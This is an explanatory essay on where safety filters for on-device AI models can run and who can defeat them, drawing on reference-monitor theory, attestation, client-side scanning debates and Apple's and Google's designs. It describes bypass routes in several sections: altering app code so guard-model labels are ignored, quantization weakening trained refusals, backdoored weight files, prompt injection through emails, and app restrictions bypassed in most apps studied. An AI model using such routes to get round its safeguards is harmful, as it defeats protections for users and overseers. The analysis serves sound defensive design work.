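# Where safety filters can run when an AI model runs on the user's device

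## What has to be trusted for an on-device safety filter to work?

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone or laptop instead of on a provider's servers. What the user types can stay on the machine, answers arrive without a network delay, and the model works offline. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list these as the main attractions in *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI on phones, and point to Google's Gemma 4 family, which includes two versions for phones. To fit a model onto such hardware, developers usually quantize it, which means storing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) with fewer bits.

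Developers often pair an AI model with a safety filter, software that checks the model's input or output against a content policy and can block it. Policies vary by provider but commonly cover threats, sexually explicit material and incitement to violence. When the model runs in a data centre, the filter can run there too, out of the user's reach. When the model runs on a phone, the model, the filter and the code that connects them are all on a device the developer does not control, so whether the filter protects anyone depends on more than its accuracy.

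### Four kinds of check

When an assistant on a phone turns down a request, any of several mechanisms may be responsible, and they fail in different ways.

A model can be trained to refuse unsafe prompts. This training is usually called *alignment*, and *Legilimens* (2024), a paper on moderating hosted models, distinguishes it from content moderation, in which filters block unsafe prompts and responses. Strictly speaking, a trained refusal is not a safety filter, because no separate component examines the text. The refusal depends on the model's weights, so any change to them may alter it, even a change made without hostile intent. *Could Mobile AI be Exploited?* (2024) compared small models on a server with their on-device versions and found that the on-device versions answered prompts they should have refused. The paper attributed this to quantization, the only difference it found between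 the two.

A guard model is a separate model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard models output a label directly, whereas an ordinary Llama model needs a special prompt to give a yes-or-no judgement (*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, 2026). A guard model can check the input before the main model runs, or check the main model's output. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a light classifier that can do both, which developers can use through a Singapore government platform. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) runs an input check on the phone itself and reports how long it took on three handsets. On-device classifiers can also check images. The Android service examined in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) uses one to detect nudity, and the user then sees a blurred image and a warning.

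A guard model only produces a label, so ordinary code in the app has to act on it. That code is a third kind of check, along with simpler rules such as a maximum input length or a fixed menu of questions. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) draws roughly this distinction among the restrictions it found in 181 Android apps. Some worked through the language model, for example through a hidden instruction to discuss only travel, and others were in the app or the servers behind it.

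Finally, a provider can run the check on a server and send back only what passes. The text then has to leave the phone, so the user loses some of the privacy and all of the offline use that made a local model attractive.

### One request, link by link

Suppose a user asks a chat app for help writing a threatening letter to a neighbour. The app runs its model on the device and checks both the input and the output. For either check to work, every component between the stored model and the screen must behave as designed. This sequence of components is called a trusted execution chain.

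The **stored model file** has to be trusted first. Besides the weights, it contains or comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and sometimes a list of labels for interpreting a classifier's outputs. All of this has to match what the developer tested, for both the guard model and the main model. An attacker with write access to a published model can replace it with an altered copy before it reaches the user's phone. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes this case in its threat model.

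Next, a **loader** reads the file into memory and a **runtime** carries out the model's arithmetic, using the processor, the graphics chip or an AI accelerator. The loader must open the right file, and the copy in memory must stay unaltered while the model runs. Encrypting the stored file does not protect that copy, because in ordinary designs the runtime needs the decrypted weights. *FlexServe* (2026) addresses the theft of weights and user data from a running model by an attacker who controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. But a kernel that can read an app's memory can ordinarily change it too, which matters more for a safety filter than theft does.

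The filter also depends on **prompt assembly**, in which the app joins the user's words to hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps an email or a web page. The instructions have to reach the model intact, and the model has to receive the same text that passed the input check. If the check covers only the user's sentence and the app adds an email afterwards, the email reaches the model unchecked.

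Security engineers describe this problem in terms of a trust boundary, the line in a system beyond which nobody can assume that data or code is unaltered. According to MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, validation allows data to cross safely from the untrusted side to the trusted side. The weakness occurs when a program mixes both kinds of data in one structure, so that programmers lose track of what they have validated. An assembled prompt fits this description almost exactly. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for later components accepting the output of earlier ones without checking it independently. Most of the models in his tests ran on providers' servers, so his results do not measure phones, but the pattern can occur in any chain of components. He also points out that stored text from earlier turns can re-enter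 a system without being checked again.

The **input check** now classifies the prompt. Its weights, its copy of the policy, the threshold at which a score becomes "unsafe", and the label it returns to the app all have to be intact. If the label is "safe", the **model** writes a draft. The model can still refuse at this step, as it was trained to, provided that its weights and hidden instructions are still the ones the developer intended.

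The **output check** must receive the draft that the user would see, and must finish before the user sees it. Many chat apps display an answer while the model is still producing it. In those apps, the check has to work on fragments and keep up with them, or the user will see the opening lines before they have been checked.

The last parts that must be trusted are the **app** and the **screen**. The app must withhold the draft when the label is "unsafe", and the screen must show only what the app passes to it. A blocked draft may still be in memory, where other software with enough privilege, such as the operating system, could read and display it. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) notes that a fully malicious supplier of the operating system could read files, observe memory and forge the evidence that users see. The paper leaves that case out of its own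 privacy audit and counts the supplier's components among the things an auditor has to trust.

### A verdict that the app can ignore

An on-device safety filter depends most on its simplest part, the few lines of app code that act on the guard model's label. Suppose 100 requests break the policy and the guard model correctly flags 99 of them. The app as shipped blocks answers to those 99. If someone alters the app to display every answer regardless of the label, all 100 answers appear unless the main model itself refuses. The guard model still flags 99 of 100, so its benchmark score would be the same.

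Suppose a filter flags a share *r* of policy-breaking requests, and a share *e* of those flags leads to a block. The filter then stops *r* × *e* of the policy-breaking requests. With *r* = 0.99 and *e* = 0 it stops none of them, while a mediocre filter with *r* = 0.7 and *e* = 1 stops 70%. Accuracy tests measure *r*, but everything in the chain after the classifier affects *e*.

Relying on a security check that the user can modify is a known mistake in software design. MITRE's *CWE-602* gives the example of a program on the user's machine that checks a password and then sends the server a command to change an address. The server carries out the command without confirming that the check took place, so anyone who can modify the program can remove the check and still send the command. MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. It still considers the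 client's check useful because it gives honest users quick feedback and can help reveal attacks. If the server receives input that an unaltered client would have rejected, that input is suspicious. But this remedy isn't available for a model that runs entirely on the phone, because there is no server to repeat the check.

### The standard: a reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for this kind of mechanism since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, even though some of them could write and run any program they liked. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's answer, the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The panel set three requirements for the hardware and software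 that carry this out:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

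Anderson then applied the test to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it repeatedly. The panel put little weight on break-in tests that fail, because a team that finds no hole still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

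The requirements are still in use. NIST, the US standards agency, repeats them almost word for word in its catalogue of security controls, in the entry reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-25 Reference Monitor*. It is safer to read "tamper-proof" as "tamper-resistant", since no known mechanism withstands every attacker.

On the phone in the example, the second requirement means that every route from the app to the model, and from the model to the screen, must pass through the filter. Cached answers can bypass it, as can text added to the prompt after the filter has checked it. The requirement also means that if the app decides when to call the guard model, the app is part of the security mechanism, and so is the operating system if it can change the app.

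The trusted computing base of a protection is all the hardware and software whose failure would defeat it. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* likewise includes hardware, firmware and software in its definition. For an ordinary filter in an ordinary app, the trusted computing base includes the chip and its firmware, the kernel, the runtime, the app and two model files, which is far more than anyone could analyse completely.

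The third requirement is also hard to meet because a guard model is a large set of learned numbers, and no current method can establish how it will label every possible prompt. The sensible response is to separate the classifier from the code that enforces its decisions. The enforcing code calls the classifier, reads the label, and releases or withholds the text. It can be short, and engineers can hold it to all three requirements. They can only test the classifier's judgement on a sample of prompts. A filter divided this way that meets Anderson's standard therefore guarantees that its verdicts take effect, but not that they are right.

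The 1972 report assumes that guards and locked rooms protect the machine and that the hardware works properly. This assumption fits phones badly, because a phone is in the physical control of its owner, who may be the person the filter is supposed to stop.

### Who runs the links

In a cloud service, the user's device collects the input, sends a request and shows the result. The provider stores and runs the model, and controls every step between receiving the request and delivering the answer. A user who rewrites the app can change what it sends and how it displays the answer, but can't control whether the server runs its filter, and the server never sends a blocked answer to the device.

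Moving the model onto the phone moves all those links with it. The phone may be compromised, meaning that someone other than the filter's designer can alter its apps, operating system or memory. This definition covers phones whose owners have deliberately taken full control of them, as well as phones infected with malware. For the filter's purposes, the two cases are alike, even though owners do nothing improper by changing a phone they bought.

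Whether a restriction can be trusted depends on who controls the machine where the check takes effect, not simply on whether the model is local or remote. Ibrahim and colleagues could bypass at least one restriction in 127 of the 181 apps they studied, most of which called remote models. They assumed an attacker able to tamper with the app and its network traffic. The count includes limits on topics and the number of queries as well as moderation, so it is not a failure rate for safety filters. It still shows that using a remote model does little to protect a restriction that depends on the app.

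### Keeping some links out of the owner's reach

If the owner may control every component the filter depends on, a designer who wants the filter to keep working has to put part of it out of the owner's control. Phones have two features that designers can build on to do this.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that the main operating system cannot read or alter. *RFC 9397*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, defines a TEE as an environment where nobody can tamper with the code inside, and where outside code can neither read nor change the data that the inside code uses. Placing the enforcing part of a filter in a TEE would stop the kernel from silently rewriting it. The kernel could still matter in other ways, for instance if it decides whether a prompt reaches the TEE, because isolation does not ensure that the filter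 runs.

The second is attestation, in which the device uses a hardware-protected key to sign a statement of which code was loaded and, in some designs, what that code produced. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the usual procedure. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against reference values and a policy, and a third party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide how to treat the device. The evidence builds up in layers, with each measurement taken before the next layer starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system; the bootloader measures the kernel; and the kernel can then measure an app. For a safety filter, the measurements would have to cover the guard model and the code that enforces its label, because a correct report about the kernel alone doesn't establish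 that either is unmodified.

Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the system and act on that decision. When a phone is offline and nobody is asking for evidence, even a valid attestation has no effect on what appears on the screen.

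One of their use cases is close to this one. A manufacturer wants to run a model on devices it has sold while hiding the model's details from attackers, who may include the customers. The manufacturer's server therefore releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device has passed attestation. The aim is secrecy, which has also been the main aim of research on protecting on-device models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, as did about a quarter of the attack papers. Similarly, in their overview of defences, Huang and colleagues list model stealing as the only attack that the TEE designs defend against. Most of the research they surveyed concerned image models.

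A safety filter needs integrity, meaning that nobody can change its weights, skip it or discard its label. With integrity, it could protect people even if its weights were public. A design that keeps a model secret may also provide some integrity, but a result showing that the design prevents theft does not establish this.

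## Whom is the filter meant to stop?

Owners of a "compromised device" can want very different things, and that changes what a designer has to do. Someone who turns on a filter to blur unsolicited nude photos has no reason to tamper with it, so it can protect them even if any owner could disable it in a minute. But a filter meant to stop an owner from getting help with a threatening letter would be ineffective if it were that easy to disable.

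### Seven parties

The table lists seven parties that a designer might want the filter to stop. The last column assumes that the filter runs in an ordinary app, without secure hardware.

| Party | Access | Incentive | What a local filter can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing user whom the filter protects | Full control of the phone | Wants the filter to work | As much as the classifier's accuracy allows. The main risks are errors and faults, not tampering |
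| Owner who wants the filter off | Full control of the phone and unlimited time | Wants answers that the policy forbids | Stops casual attempts and delays determined ones |
| Outsider who writes content the model reads | None to the phone. Supplies an email, web page or document | Wants the assistant to leak data or act against the user | The filter stays intact, so it can catch what its classifier recognises, if the content passes through it |
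| Another app | Ordinary permissions on the same phone | Wants free use of the model, or data that the assistant can reach | The operating system keeps the app away from the filter's files and memory. The filter must still check every app's requests |
| Malware with full control | Can read and change any app's memory | Usually wants data or money | Nothing reliable |
| Reseller | Holds the phone before the buyer does | Earns money from added software, or from selling phones as "unrestricted" | Nothing reliable if the reseller altered the system |
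| Platform provider | Writes and updates the operating system, and often the filter | May face commercial or legal pressure to weaken the filter or widen its targets | Cannot restrain the company that supplies it |

The willing user and the unwilling owner have the same access and differ only in what they want, so a designer can't use a security test of the software to decide which of them to plan for.

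Malware with full control of the device is a stronger attacker than another app, but it often has little use for an unfiltered model. An intruder who can already read every message doesn't need the assistant to reveal them. The intruder does have a reason to disable the filter when it could prevent theft, for instance by warning the user that a payment request looks fraudulent. A reseller's changes are harder to notice, because the buyer may want the filter and believe that it works.

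### Access classes, and what they leave out

Chung and Badhe offer a more formal way to state whom a protection has been tested against. Their method audits the privacy of AI features built into operating systems, and each audit must declare one or more of these access classes:

- A0: an author of content who plants instructions or false facts in something the assistant reads.
- A1: an app with ordinary permissions, including the app that hosts the AI feature.
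- A2: an outside service or person to whom the assistant's tools send data.
- A3: a co-user of the device, such as a relative who shares a tablet.
- A4: an administrator, repair technician or forensic examiner.
- A5: an operator of a cloud service that receives requests the phone can't handle, or of a service that collects usage data.
- A6: malware on the device that lacks root access, meaning full administrative control.

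The labels alone are too coarse for a test, so the audit also has to record details such as whether the phone was locked. A co-user with a separate account differs from one who picks up an unlocked phone, and an administrator may be able to manage a phone but not read its contents. The choice of class also depends on who is at risk. Chung and Badhe mention abuse survivors, whose partners may have authorised access to a shared device, and workers whose employers manage their phones.

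A result for one class doesn't carry over to a stronger one. A higher-numbered class also isn't stronger in every way. A cloud operator in A5 may see requests that a repair technician in A4 never sees, but have no physical access to the phone.

The outsider belongs to class A0 in the table, and the other app to A1. A reseller who does not modify the operating system resembles the repair technician in A4. The table has no class for the unwilling owner, because a privacy audit exists to protect the owner. A filter meant to restrain the owner therefore needs an extra class, for someone who holds the phone, knows its passcode and may have root access. That person has more power than the malware in A6.

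Chung and Badhe exclude malicious providers, root and kernel compromise, and hardware side channels (leaks through physical effects such as timing) from the audit. They call the provider "semi-trusted". They assume that it isn't trying to steal from its users, but still examine careless data retention, overly broad default settings and later changes to the software.

These limits suit a study of ordinary privacy failures, but they leave a safety filter untested in the hardest cases. Even if a filter passes every test against A6 malware, the result no longer applies once the malware gains root access, and it doesn't show how likely that is. The result also doesn't cover an owner who has unlocked the operating system. If the provider has quietly weakened the filter, the logs and notices that an auditor would consult come from that same provider. The audit doesn't show whether any of these excluded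 cases is safe. It is therefore misleading to summarize an A6 result as "secure against local malware" rather than "tested against malware without root access".

### Would the owner just use another model?

There is a good argument that developers needn't worry much about an owner who doesn't want the filter. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it without a filter. An owner who can do this gains little by defeating the filter on a weaker model that came with the phone.

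*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) supplies much of the basis for this substitution argument. De Gregorio writes that once weights are public, users can run the model independently, so access controls, secure hardware and monitoring no longer restrict them. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, at far lower cost than training it from scratch. As an example of what public models can do, he cites DeepSeek-R1, which scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. He grants that such tests have limits, and the paper is a policy analysis with no experiments of its own. But its central point hardly needs them, because a developer can't enforce a filter on a copy that someone else runs.

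The argument can be put more exactly. Let *v* be what the phone's model would be worth to the owner without its filter, and *c* the cost of defeating the filter. Let *V* and *C* be the value of the best open-weight substitute and the cost of setting it up. Defeating the filter is the better choice only if

*v* − *c* > *V* − *C*.

Suppose the owner measures everything in hours of effort, with *v* = 5, *c* = 2, *V* = 8 and *C* = 1. Defeating the filter yields *v* − *c* = 3 and the substitute yields *V* − *C* = 7, so the owner picks the substitute. If the developer makes the filter harder to defeat and raises *c* to 5, the owner still gets 7 from the substitute, so the change protects nobody. But if *V* is only 2, the substitute yields 1, and the stronger filter cuts the owner's best result from 3 to 1.

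The argument is strongest for an adult with an unlocked phone whose built-in model is small and has no special abilities. This is especially true if the model is open-weight, since the owner can download the same weights without the app. The owner can also run a substitute model on a home computer. A filter may still stop people who act on impulse and wouldn't bother to install anything, but a simple filter would do this nearly as well as a hardened one.

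It fails in four kinds of case.

On a **locked device**, such as a school tablet or a managed work phone, the user can't install another model. This matters less if the user has a second device, but an employer may still reasonably want to control what happens on a work phone.

**Children's accounts** are locked for a different reason, and the law may soon require a filter that the user can't switch off. In September 2026 the UK government announced legislation to stop under-18s from taking, viewing or sending nude images on their devices. Under the principles in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), filters that detect nudity must be on by default across the whole device, including the camera and third-party apps, and only an adult who has passed an age check may lift the block.

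These filters check images rather than a language model's answers, but they have the same substitution problem. Apple had already turned on safety features by default for UK users whom it hadn't verified as adults. But the Home Office's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* points out that Apple's nudity detection didn't cover the camera or third-party messaging services, so a child could use a different app. Blocking nudity across the whole device removes that substitute, but it also restricts every adult who hasn't proved their age. In The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026), the head of the children's charity NSPCC urges ministers to act quickly, while the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls child protection a "noble goal" but objects to digital ID checks and surveillance software. The government had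 not yet decided which devices the rules would cover.

The argument also fails when the phone's model has abilities that no public model matches. Suppose a phone maker's private model could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and open-weight models could not. An owner who wanted to commit fraud would then have a good reason to attack that model's filter. That reason lasts only until a public model can do the same, so a developer has to compare the model with public ones again after each major release.

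Finally, a substitute model has no **access to private data**. An assistant built into the operating system may be able to search the user's messages and send email. Someone who plants instructions in a web page wants to exploit that access, which a powerful model on their own computer wouldn't give them. The same applies to another app that tries to obtain data through the assistant. The substitution argument therefore applies only to the device's owner and doesn't justify weaker protection against anyone else.

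### When the filter reports on its owner

Client-side scanning is a disputed example of software that works against the owner of the phone it runs on. It checks messages or photos on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, and in most proposals reports matches to someone else. Governments became interested in it as messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message and so prevents the provider from scanning messages on its servers.

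Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) proposed two filters that show the contrast clearly. One, for children's accounts in the Messages app, would use a classifier on the phone to detect sexually explicit photos, blur them and warn the child, who could still choose to look. Apple would learn nothing, but in some cases the phone could notify the parents that the child had viewed or sent the photo.

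The other filter would have checked photos on their way to iCloud, Apple's online storage, for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The phone would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint and compare it with fingerprints from child protection organisations. Cryptography would hide the result from the phone and its owner. The phone would upload an encrypted voucher with each photo, and Apple could read the matching vouchers only if an account exceeded a set number of matches, initially thirty. If an Apple employee confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare supported the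 design because it would reveal offenders while keeping other photos private.

Fourteen security researchers objected to scanning on the user's device in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They contrast it with antivirus software and ad blockers, which protect the user, and conclude that scanning "acts against the user". Some of their reasons concern surveillance. The phone's owner can't inspect the list of targets, because the material is illegal to possess, and everyone who helps compile the list becomes part of the trusted computing base of every phone that uses it. Apple planned to accept only fingerprints supplied by organisations in two jurisdictions, and to scan only photos bound for iCloud. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple could drop either limit under government pressure, and that a software update could extend the scan to text or to files that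 never leave the phone.

They also doubt that scanning would catch its intended targets. Anyone who has the phone can study the scanner at leisure, and outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse-engineer an early version of Apple's fingerprinting software. If the scanner is inside one messaging app, offenders can move to another, and those who stay lose privacy for little benefit.

The best-known reply is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), by two officials in the UK's security agencies writing in a personal capacity. It begins with the scale of the harm. In 2021, the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the US clearing house, and UK police arrested or questioned over 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse and protected more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that nobody can yet trace how many of those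 cases began with a report from a technology company. As a safeguard, they propose that child protection charities agree on one list of targets, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and let outsiders audit it.

Levy and Robinson's most useful point for safety filters is that tampering matters only in some uses. They expect offenders who share images with each other to use modified apps that don't report accurately. A child who is being groomed is very unlikely to do this. For that case, they suggest a language model that runs entirely on the phone, recognises the signs of grooming, and encourages the child to report the conversation. The child is the willing user from the table, so the filter can work without any defence against the user.

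One reply to the objection that scanning turns a phone against its owner is that all users benefit from not receiving abusive images, and that some fraud detection and antivirus tools already incriminate the people who use them. This is true but only partly answers the objection, because people usually choose antivirus software and can remove it, while the case for scanning depends on covering people who would refuse it.

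Abelson and colleagues overstate the opposing case when they claim that their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies. If only the user sees a warning, and can turn the feature off, most of the harms they describe don't arise. Their worry about later changes is still fair, since Levy and Robinson themselves suggest that a phone might sometimes report a grooming offender without the child's approval, if the danger were imminent and the detection highly reliable. A warning sent to parents can also do harm because, as Abelson and colleagues note, it could reveal that a teenager is gay before the teenager has chosen to tell them.

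Apple kept the filter in Messages and abandoned the one for iCloud, a decision that IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) dates to December 2022. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* quotes an August 2023 letter in which Apple gave reasons close to the researchers' own. It said that it could not build the system without endangering users' security and privacy, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

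European law has moved the same way for now. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that EU governments considered scanning on the device with the user's consent, and that in October 2025 the Danish presidency proposed dropping mandatory detection orders. Temporary rules let providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028. They rule out client-side scanning of encrypted messages, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. Talks on permanent rules have also provisionally excluded encrypted content, the anoni.net community reports in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The next round is due on 8 December 2026. The wider argument continues, and the campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against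 indiscriminate scanning.

A filter on a local language model usually falls somewhere between Apple's two designs. It can restrict the owner without reporting them, for example by refusing to help write a threatening letter, so most of the objections about surveillance don't apply. Tampering is still a problem, because the owner has the phone and a motive to remove the filter. If the developer adds a report to the provider, the surveillance objections apply too, and the owner has another reason to disable the filter.

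## Where do phones and apps place their checks today?

A phone maker can build a safety filter into the operating system, so that every app using the built-in model must go through it. An app developer can also write checks into the app itself. Someone who alters an app can remove the checks inside it, but can't reach a filter that runs in a separate program as long as the operating system is intact, because the system keeps each app out of other programs' memory. Apple and Google both supply filters with their built-in models, and both leave some of the checking to the app.

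### Apple's Foundation Models framework

Apps use Apple's on-device language model through the Foundation Models framework, a library of functions that Apple introduced in 2025. The model comes with the operating system, and Apple's own writing tools use it too. In June 2026 Apple described two current versions. One has 3 billion parameters. The other, for Apple's most capable hardware, has 20 billion and activates 1 to 4 billion of them at a time.

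Apple calls its safety filters guardrails. Its developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that they check both input and output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and any tool calls, in which the model asks the app to run a function such as a mail search. The output check is meant to catch harmful text even if a prompt was crafted to get past the input check. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error. In the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team confirms that one error code means the prompt triggered the guardrails.

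If the output guardrail blocks a threatening letter, the letter-writing app gets an error instead of the draft. The developer doesn't have to write code to enforce the verdict, so can't get that code wrong. Whether someone could bypass the guardrails by altering the app depends on where the guardrails run. An app loads a framework's code into its own memory, while the model belongs to the operating system, and Apple's staff don't say whether the guardrails run in the app or in the operating system. They also don't explain how the output guardrail checks an answer while the framework is streaming it to the screen in pieces.

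Apple leaves app-specific safety measures to the developer. Its staff compare the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Besides the guardrails, the developer can write safety instructions, which Apple trained the model to prioritize over the user's prompt. The developer also decides how freely users can write prompts, from open text to a fixed list. A recipe app might add an allergy warning, and a trivia app might add a list of banned keywords or its own classifier.

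The staff concede that safety instructions are not "bulletproof", and they warn developers never to put users' text or other untrusted content in them. They don't say whether the guardrails check only the tool call or also the text it returns, such as an email with planted instructions.

A developer can also relax the guardrails. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer describes using a more permissive setting that doesn't apply to structured data, such as a filled-in form. An Apple employee writes in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that turning the guardrails off is appropriate only in some cases, and that the model may refuse anyway. Since the app chooses the setting, this part of the policy is only as trustworthy as the app. Most of the complaints in these threads, however, are about guardrails that block harmless content. *False-positive guardrail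 blocks guided generation for sports data*, for example, is about a harmless sporting name.

Apple can change the guardrails without any action by the developer. According to *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), Apple adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and made further changes for iOS 27. The developer with the permissive setting reported that, around the release of iOS 26.5, requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier began to fail. One report isn't enough to establish that Apple tightened the filter, but developers can't assume that their users still have the filter they tested.

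In 2026 Apple also opened the framework to other companies' models. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows how a developer can change a line of code to replace Apple's model with a downloaded open-weight model, or with a server model from Anthropic or Google. A software package from the model's provider then receives the whole conversation, runs the model and streams back the answer. The speaker in that talk never mentions guardrails, and in *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* Apple's staff discuss them only for Apple's own on-device model. A model that uses Apple's interface may therefore not get Apple's filter. A server model's provider may filter it remotely, but a downloaded model might have only the refusals it learned in training unless the developer adds a check.

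Mac users no longer need an app to reach the model. macOS 27 includes a command-line tool that can call the on-device model or a larger one on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, and Apple also offers a Python library. Anyone using these tools bypasses the protections an app's developer would have added, leaving only the model's trained refusals and whatever guardrails Apple applies.

### Android's AICore

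Google's documents show more clearly that the filter runs outside the app. Its on-device model, Gemini Nano, runs in AICore, a system service (a background program that takes requests from apps and returns results). A diagram in Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation shows AICore processing the input for safety, running the model, and then processing the output for safety. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) explains that the filters evaluate both the prompt and the result before the app receives the result. An altered app therefore can't skip the check or ignore its label, as long as AICore and the operating system are intact.

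The filters are the last of several layers. Google trains Gemini Nano with safety in mind and adapts it to particular tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Zhang and Couque report that the LoRA training includes safety examples relevant to the task, so that the adapted model keeps its refusals. The Android Developers Blog (2025) lists the same kinds of protection for the ML Kit GenAI APIs, which apps use to access AICore.

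Google has also moved some prompt assembly out of the app. Zhang and Couque give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies to messages. Normally the keyboard would need to read the conversation. In Google's design, code in a protected area reads it and passes it to Gemini Nano without giving the keyboard direct access. The main purpose is privacy, but the keyboard also has less opportunity to change the text before it reaches the model.

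Other apps have more control over the prompt. The interface offers ready-made functions for tasks such as summarizing and proofreading, but Google's *Send custom requests with Gemini Nano direct model access* describes how apps can send free-form requests, including images. The app also decides what the model receives as the chat history, although AICore still filters the request.

AICore also limits when and how much an app can use the model. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, it sets a quota for each app and refuses requests from any app that isn't in the foreground.

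Google controls the model and its updates. AICore has no direct internet access, so it downloads models through a separate app whose code is public. AICore is also isolated from most other software on the phone, and Google can change the list of exceptions only through a full Android update. Google doesn't specify whether the filters arrive with the model, with AICore or with Android. jetstream.blog reports that AICore keeps the old version for up to three days after an update so that the phone can revert if the new one fails. If the old version includes the filters, reverting would also undo any fixes the update made to them.

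Google's summarization function doesn't work on phones with an unlocked bootloader, according to Google documentation quoted by Android Authority. Unlocking the bootloader lets an owner install a modified operating system. Disabling the function on these phones is safer than leaving the model available with a filter that the owner could change. But the rule helps only if the owner can't make the phone falsely report that its bootloader is locked.

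The table compares these arrangements with a check that a developer writes into an app.

| Arrangement | Who can call the model | Who can change the filter | How changes arrive | What the documents leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | Apps that use the framework, and Mac users directly | Apple. Developers can relax it in some cases | Apple describes changes by iOS version | Whether the guardrails run in the app's memory, and how they handle streamed answers and tool results |
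| Another model in Apple's framework | Apps that include the provider's package | The app's developer or the model's provider | With the app, or on the provider's server | Whether Apple's guardrails apply |
| Gemini Nano in AICore | Apps in the foreground, within a quota | Google | AICore manages model updates | How filter updates arrive, and how the phone confirms that its bootloader is locked |
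| Check in an app's own code | The app, and anyone who can alter it | The developer, and anyone who can alter the app | With the app | Varies by app |

These documents also omit the thresholds and error rates for both companies' filters, so an outsider can learn roughly where each filter runs but not how often it blocks what it should.

### An audit based on documents

Chung and Badhe tried to work out how much such documents can establish. They examined the same two interfaces, but their subject was privacy, so they didn't score safety filters. They also covered Private Cloud Compute and Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable snapshots of the screen. They drew on 24 sources, mostly the companies' public documentation, and didn't test any devices.

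Chung and Badhe scored each feature on five dimensions:

- D1: limits on the data that the feature can use.
- D2: separation between contexts, so that a fact from a medical email doesn't turn up in a work message.
- D3: control over what the feature remembers, and for how long.
- D4: control over tools and over requests that go to a server.
- D5: accountability, including who reviews changes and how users can object.

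The score is 0 only when there is positive evidence that a control is missing. It is 1 for a general statement or broad setting, 2 for a control designed for the particular feature, and 3 for an enforced control with test evidence. If the documents leave a relevant question open, the score is "undetermined" rather than 0.

| Feature | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models (2025 version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
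| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore/Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

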